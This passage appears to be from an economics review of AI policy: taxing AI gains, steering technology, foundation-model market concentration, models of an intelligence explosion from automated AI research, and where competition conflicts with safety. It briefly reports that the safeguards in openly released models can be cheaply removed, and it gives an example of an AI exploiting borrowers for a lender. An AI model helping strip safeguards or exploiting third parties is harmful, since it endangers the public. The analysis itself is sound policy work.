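| Windfall clause: a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits | Before Stage 1 | It insures the public without a new tax |
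| Universal basic capital: an ownership stake in AI companies for everyone | Before Stage 1 | People share in the gains from the start, which leaves less to redistribute |
| Taxes on AI services sold to final users | Stage 1 | They work as consumption taxes |
| Compute taxes and robot taxes | Mainly Stage 2 | They discourage useful investment in Stage 1, but in Stage 2 they reach income that nobody spends |

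The ownership schemes come first because they work as insurance. They pay most if AI takes off, just as revenue from wages falls, and little if AI stalls, when the government can still tax wages. However, a fund needs money to buy its shares, and it can lose that money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an alternative from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, an equity tax that would create public ownership of generative AI companies. Growiec and colleagues add that under universal basic capital, people must not be able to sell their stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

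In their article for policymakers, Korinek and Lockwood advise against a compute tax, comparing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Anthropic, which buys large amounts of computing power, would benefit if governments followed that advice. Korinek was on the company's advisory council at the time, but according to an editor's note, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

### The case for taxing capital sooner

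Weinzierl finds capital taxes much less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He thinks they do so partly because people are more willing to accept an economic system when its biggest winners contribute, a benefit that standard models leave out. He expects this to matter even more once the owners of AI are enormously rich. In the published paper, Korinek and Lockwood credit him with the related point that today's tax systems may already be fairly well placed for the transition. But they also note that companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the normal return that a harvesting tax would have to capture.

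He is more concerned about what happens to people who lose their work. He doubts that a large basic income would help them enough and would rather subsidize jobs that give people meaning or draw on distinctly human talents. Korinek and Lockwood respond by citing Korinek and Juelfs's argument against tying support to work.

Growiec and colleagues compare the proposals by their effect on inequality. They expect computers and robots to become the bottleneck of a fully automated economy, so nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of that hardware. In that economy, universal basic capital and capital taxes that fund a basic income would reduce inequality more than a consumption tax would. A token tax would reduce it least, because AI software would become abundant and its share of income would shrink toward zero. However, they deliberately leave out how people's saving and investment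 respond to each tax, so their ranking doesn't show how much each would reduce growth. That response is Korinek and Lockwood's main reason for sparing capital from taxes in Stage 1.

A stronger argument for acting early comes from models in which some workers cannot easily change jobs. In *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that the government should tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the labor force, and stop once those workers retire. This is nearly the reverse of Korinek and Lockwood's order. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that taxing AI becomes optimal once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which they think could happen soon. Korinek's extreme scenario for 2030, in which pay rises in manual work and falls in offices, would give office workers a reason to consider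 switching.

Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out workers whose skills lose value, because nobody's earning ability changes in it. Their advice against early robot taxes is therefore weakest during the transition, when there would be many such workers.

### Using taxes to steer technology

Taxes also influence which technologies companies develop. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and the Columbia University economist Joseph Stiglitz study when governments should use this influence to favor inventions that raise demand for workers.

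If one invention adds 10 to the income of capital owners and takes 4 from workers, while another adds 1 for owners and 3 for workers, the first raises total income more. If transfers cost nothing, owners can pay workers 7 and both groups end up 3 ahead, so the government should allow the first invention and redistribute. But if half of every transfer is lost to administration and weaker incentives, owners have to give up 14 for workers to receive 7. Owners then end up 4 behind, and the second invention is the better choice. Companies would still pick the first, because they don't count the wages that other people lose.

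As technology makes workers poorer, steering it to raise wages at first becomes more valuable, but beyond a certain point it becomes less effective. A 10% increase in all wages equals 6% of output when the labor share is 60%, but only 2% when it is 20%. Once the labor share is low, Korinek and Stiglitz would put more weight on redistribution and steer technology toward improving people's lives instead of raising their productivity.

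The features that make a tax good for raising revenue tend to make it useless for steering companies' decisions about automation. For example, *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that a proportional tax on profits doesn't affect a company's decision to automate. If automation would raise its profit from 8 to 10, a 50% tax reduces those figures to 4 and 5, so the company still automates. A charge of 3 for each robot it needs would make automating less profitable than not automating.

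Korinek's positions on robot taxes are in tension. He and Lockwood warn that these taxes would discourage useful investment in Stage 1, while he and Stiglitz support them to protect wages before labor has lost most of its value. Both positions can be right, since the first is about revenue and the second is about wages. But neither paper estimates whether the gain to workers would outweigh the lost output, which would help a government decide whether to tax robots.

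Acemoglu (2023) gives steering a much larger role. In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, submitted to the same Senate forum that Korinek addressed, he makes AI that helps workers the main aim of policy. One of his examples is an electrician who diagnoses rare faults using an AI that draws on thousands of similar cases. He recommends federal research money for such tools, clearer property rights over data, limits on workplace surveillance and a more balanced tax code. By his figures, companies and workers together pay 25–30% in tax on labor, while companies and their owners pay only about 5% on equipment and computers.

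Korinek and Lockwood's proposed shift to consumption taxes would do little to close the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on capital. By the equivalence they describe between consumption and wage taxes, a 25% consumption tax leaves a worker no better off than a 20% tax on her wage. The normal return on a machine would remain untaxed. Acemoglu would close the gap by cutting payroll taxes, reducing deductions for capital or raising corporate taxes.

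This stems from a disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu expects it to automate only some of the tasks people perform, so a policy of making workers more productive could help indefinitely. Korinek takes seriously the possibility that machines will be able to do all of them, in which case steering would help only temporarily.

### Countries with no AI companies to tax

A government can redistribute the gains from AI only if it can tax those who receive them. Many developing countries compete in world markets through cheap labor and natural resources. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that AI could reduce the value of both. An entire country could then become poorer while the gains went abroad. No international system compensates countries for such losses, and governments mostly look after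 their own citizens. Korinek and Stiglitz propose global tax rules that would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders, along with a worldwide minimum tax on capital. In his 2026 Bank of England lecture, Korinek still described the distribution of income between countries as the most severe part of the problem.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulates a country that imports its AI. Its companies pay license fees worth about an eighth of output to a foreign owner, and foreigners gradically come to own about 70% of its capital. These figures follow from his assumptions and are not forecasts. In his model, corporate, robot and token taxes largely fail to capture the fees. The country can tax them only by taxing AI revenue earned within its borders or by withholding part of each payment sent abroad. Since businesses pay the fees, Korinek and Lockwood's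 exemption for business use would be costly for such a country, even if it suits the United States.

Even those taxes require a sale inside the country. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with an American AI system, Filipino workers lose their wages. Because the bank buys the system in the United States, the Philippine government has neither profits nor a sale to tax.

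## Keeping AI markets competitive, and where that conflicts with safety

Competition policy tries to prevent monopoly profits by keeping enough rivals in the market to hold prices down, while taxes can recover those profits after companies have earned them. Korinek did his main work on competition with Jai Vipra, a researcher at Cornell University. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they studied the market for foundation models, the large AI models that companies train once at high cost and then adapt to many uses. They found fierce competition and warned that it might not last. Anthropic, which now employs Korinek, is one of the companies they rank.

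### Four drafts in 14 months

In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described a market with a single leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. In their April 2024 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, they described two leaders, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Both scored about 90% on a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, while the next model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81%. They expected a market with two tiers, in which a few well-funded labs would have some market power and everyone else would compete to sell weaker models.

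The gap closed within months. The October 2024 version of *Concentrating Intelligence* counts 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and the November version counts 16 labs. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

The later versions rank models by a rating borrowed from chess. People send a request to two models and pick the better answer. If one model's rating is Δ points higher, the probability that people prefer its answer is:

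P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In September 2024 OpenAI's best model was 16 points ahead of Google's, which gives an expected win rate of 52%, and 50 points ahead of fifth-placed Meta's, which gives 57%. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the leading models were close substitutes. But the formula also makes large improvements look modest. The same OpenAI model was 130 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which gives only 68%.

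Revenue was far more concentrated. At the end of 2023, 39% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI's own products and 30% to Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models. Google had 7%. GPT-4 had almost no equals then, so these shares can't show whether customers stayed with OpenAI after rivals caught up.

The chip market had barely any competition. One estimate from February 2024 put Nvidia's share of sales of graphics processors for data centers at 98%. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, a summary of a talk Korinek gave that November, puts the share at 92% and Nvidia's gross profit margin at 75%.

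### The rising cost of staying at the frontier

Most of the cost of a foundation model comes before anyone uses it. Pre-training, which creates the model, took about $130 million of computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, is much cheaper, partly because customers often already have the data, such as a hospital's treatment records. Running the model costs little per request. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of text, which was probably close to its own cost.

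High training costs favor large companies. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $10 with 100 million. The same model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, so a company can also spread the cost over many products.

Korinek and Vipra identify three scarce inputs: compute, data and talent. Spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and in his talk Korinek extrapolated this to $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030. These projections depend heavily on the starting figure. The April draft, which also reached $1 trillion, started from an estimate that implied about $470 million of compute for Gemini. The same growth rate applied to the later figure of $130 million gives about $4 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030.

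Shortages of data and talent also favor companies with plenty of compute. Developers were running out of good public text, and 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Models can generate some of their own training text, but that takes more compute. Researchers prefer employers who offer them large amounts of compute, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them.

Rising fixed costs reduce the number of companies a market can support, unless profits before those costs keep up. Suppose AI companies together earn $30 billion a year before fixed costs, and each must spend $3 billion to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten companies. If earnings double and fixed costs triple, it can support only six, but if earnings triple and fixed costs double, it can support 15. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether earnings or fixed costs will grow faster,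 so their argument about costs shows only that concentration is a risk. The abstract of the 2025 journal version of *Concentrating intelligence* nevertheless warns of natural monopolies, which are markets that one company can serve more cheaply than several.

### How the market could tip

Many digital platforms began with years of heavy losses and fierce competition, until most rivals gave up and the survivors started to earn monopoly profits. Economists call this market tipping. Korinek and Vipra attribute it to four forces: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. They take this list from Doh-Shin Jeon of the Toulouse School of Economics, who was the discussant of their April draft, according to Economic Policy's *79 EP Panel meeting Programme* (2024).

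Economies of scale are at least as strong in AI as they were for platforms. Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. User inertia matters in both markets. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot has little reason to pay for a second.

Data feedback is harder to judge. The developer of a popular model collects more conversations, which it can use to improve the model and attract more users. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this does not guarantee dominance, because a company that is behind can catch up if each extra piece of data adds less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate halves whenever its data quadruples. The leader has a million conversations and makes errors 1% of the time, while its rival has 250,000 and makes errors 2% of the time. If both double their data, their error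 rates fall to about 0.7% and 1.4%. The leader's advantage shrinks from 1 percentage point to about 0.7, even though it collected four times as much new data as its rival.

Korinek and Vipra report Gans's argument and add that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, is more worried, and uses Google's illegal search monopoly to show how a company can gain power by controlling how future data is generated and who gets it. Gans thinks the outcome depends largely on whether companies can trade data. Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh (2025) reach a compatible result in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* In their model, better AI helps data-rich companies most, but access to processed data lets companies with weaker AI compete. These arguments support opening up access to data more than they support the prediction that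 data alone will create a monopoly.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Korinek and Vipra add that a lab with better models than its rivals can use them to develop the next generation faster, so its lead may keep growing. Platforms never had this advantage. Their evidence in 2024 was that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it.

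Korinek and three coauthors have since worked out when this kind of feedback would run out of control. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build on a simple idea from growth theory. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose it improves at the rate:

dA/dt = A^φ

If φ is 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so growth slows. If φ is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first then takes a year, all later doublings, however many, take less than two and a half years in total. φ is lower when improvements get harder to find and higher when AI helps with the research.

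The full model covers the whole economy and has two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In their column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, report that this would take surprisingly little automation:

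- AI would have to do 13% of tasks, if it automated every sector equally.
- At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would already have doubled.
- Automating a task in chip research would bring explosive growth about ten times closer than automating one in ordinary production.

The 13% figure assumes that tasks only humans can do never slow down the others. But a million AI chemists cannot speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Just above the threshold, the explosion could take many decades. In their most dramatic simulation, which leaves out bottlenecks, output becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks elsewhere are automated.

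Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes a different assumption of standard models, that progress speeds up by the same proportion every time the number of researchers doubles. It argues that a research project can only be split into so many useful pieces. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but probably later.

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily give one company a monopoly, because rivals can automate their research too. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Lermen (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and an Anthropic co-founder, who gives a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028.

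Even so, faster progress makes any lead more valuable. Suppose one lab is three months ahead and progress at both labs speeds up fourfold. The follower is still three months behind, but three months now brings as much progress as a year did before. For a while, the leader could sell a product no rival can match.

A lab could keep more of its advantage if the feedback came from better software, which it can keep to itself, than if it came from better chips, which its rivals can usually buy. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop the lowest odds of sustaining acceleration by itself, at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

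Other evidence from 2026 is also ambiguous. The steep fall in token prices that Wossnig reports could come from competition or from a monopolist whose costs were collapsing. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, which eases the shortage, but we can't tell from the total who owns the new chips. Still, the research loop has grown much stronger since 2024, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is alone at the frontier.

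### Chips, clouds and office software

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, is the other route to concentration. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models partly on data from YouTube. Nvidia sells chips and offers models. Microsoft and Google have also built AI into their office software.

Contracts can have similar effects without a merger. Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warn that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI now that Microsoft is developing competing models. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its investors not to fund its rivals. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of a smaller lab, Inflection, and paid the company $650 million for a license. Antitrust authorities looked into whether the deal was in effect a takeover.

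Korinek and Vipra concede that vertical integration can help consumers. Suppose an AI service needs one $20 chip per customer, would attract 100 customers if it were free, and loses one customer for every dollar it charges. If the chipmaker and the AI company are separate monopolies, the chipmaker's best price is $60 and the AI company's is $80, because each adds its own markup. A merged company would charge customers $60 and earn more than the two did separately. But it might also harm competition by refusing to sell chips to other AI companies.

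### Matching remedies to causes

Korinek and Vipra propose different remedies for different causes of concentration. The table's last column, which is not from their work, covers whether each remedy could make AI more dangerous.

| Cause | Remedy | Risk to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Data feedback | Public datasets, and mandatory data sharing in some cases | Low |
| User inertia | Common technical interfaces, and subscriptions that cover several companies' models | Low |
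| AI-assisted research | Publishing research results, open release of models, and quick access for outsiders to the best tools | High if the models are dangerous |
| Mergers and exclusive contracts | Power to block deals in advance, and review of investments that fall short of a merger | Indirect, through more rivals in a race |
| Favored customers | Equal access for similar customers, as with electricity | Low if companies can refuse dangerous users |

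Several of these proposals would be hard to carry out. Privacy laws such as the EU's restrict the transfer of personal data between companies, which protects users but also whichever company has the most data. The EU's Digital Markets Act could require equal access, but a company has to meet its criteria for three years before the rules apply. The AI market can change faster than that, since 16 labs overtook GPT-4 in the 20 months after its release.

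The April draft also discussed a proposal by Vipra and Sarah Myers West to separate cloud services from both chip design and model development. The November version omits the proposal.

Korinek's proposals do least to address rising fixed costs, although these are the strongest reason to expect concentration. Data sharing and easier switching would not make a frontier model cheaper to train. In *Neural Network Effects* (2024), a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests government-funded compute. That would help universities and small companies, but matching a leading lab would require billions of dollars a year if costs kept rising at the rate he describes. If the market were a natural monopoly, governments would do better to regulate the monopolist's prices and access than to keep subsidizing rivals.

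### Where competition conflicts with safety

Korinek and Vipra admit that their remedies could conflict with safety. Openly released models are excellent for competition because anyone can download them, but this also makes them available to criminals. Meta trained safeguards into its open models before release, but Korinek noted in his talk that anyone could remove those safeguards for less than a million dollars. Competition may also tempt developers to skimp on safety research. Korinek and Vipra write that if AI became seriously dangerous, governments might have to give up the benefits of competition.

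They don't say who should make that decision or how dangerous AI would have to be. In his summary, Korinek would promote open release only for systems "deemed safe" but doesn't name a body to judge them, and he accepts that safety may require "some degree of centralized control". These gaps matter because developers can't recall a model once people have copied it, and because the leading labs would benefit from a finding that only they can be trusted with advanced AI. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of the April draft, warns that dominant AI companies could become powerful enough to shape their own regulation.

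Most of the remedies could work under a strict safety policy. Common interfaces and merger control don't give anyone access to dangerous models. The conflict is greatest over AI-assisted research, where a leading lab could gain its largest advantage and where the proposed remedy is to share that lab's methods and tools. Governments could at least require labs to report privately on how much of their research AI is doing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls for this kind of visibility. The reports would not help rivals catch up, but regulators could use them to see whether one lab was pulling ahead.

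Concentration does not always make AI safer. According to the journal's summary, if one or two companies supplied AI to much of the economy, an error or attack could affect everyone at once.

### Whose goals AI should serve

Safety researchers often ask whether an AI system does what its operator wants. In their chapter *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish this from whether the system also serves the rest of society. A model that sells loans by exploiting borrowers' weaknesses may do exactly what the lender intended. Technical work on obedience would not fix this, and competition might make it worse if other lenders had to copy the method to survive. Rules about harm to third parties would still be necessary in a perfectly competitive market.

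Korinek extends the argument to relations between countries. His 2024 paper on economic policy treats AI safety as a global public good, which benefits every country, including those that don't help pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five countries. Its total benefit is 20, but no country would pay 10 by itself to receive 4, so the countries need an agreement to share the cost. Korinek therefore wants international institutions for AI.

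Acting alone is especially difficult for the EU, which had no company among the leading labs. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic delayed some releases there, and that heavy regulation could drive foreign companies away.

In his talk, Korinek said he would favor slowing AI progress slightly, but that competition made this hard. Even if Google and OpenAI agreed to slow down, companies abroad would push ahead. He thought a global agreement would need a way to track who has large amounts of compute, and that countries could then jointly fund alignment research. Nvidia's dominance is a problem for competition policy, but it would make the tracking easier because inspectors would have few sellers to watch.
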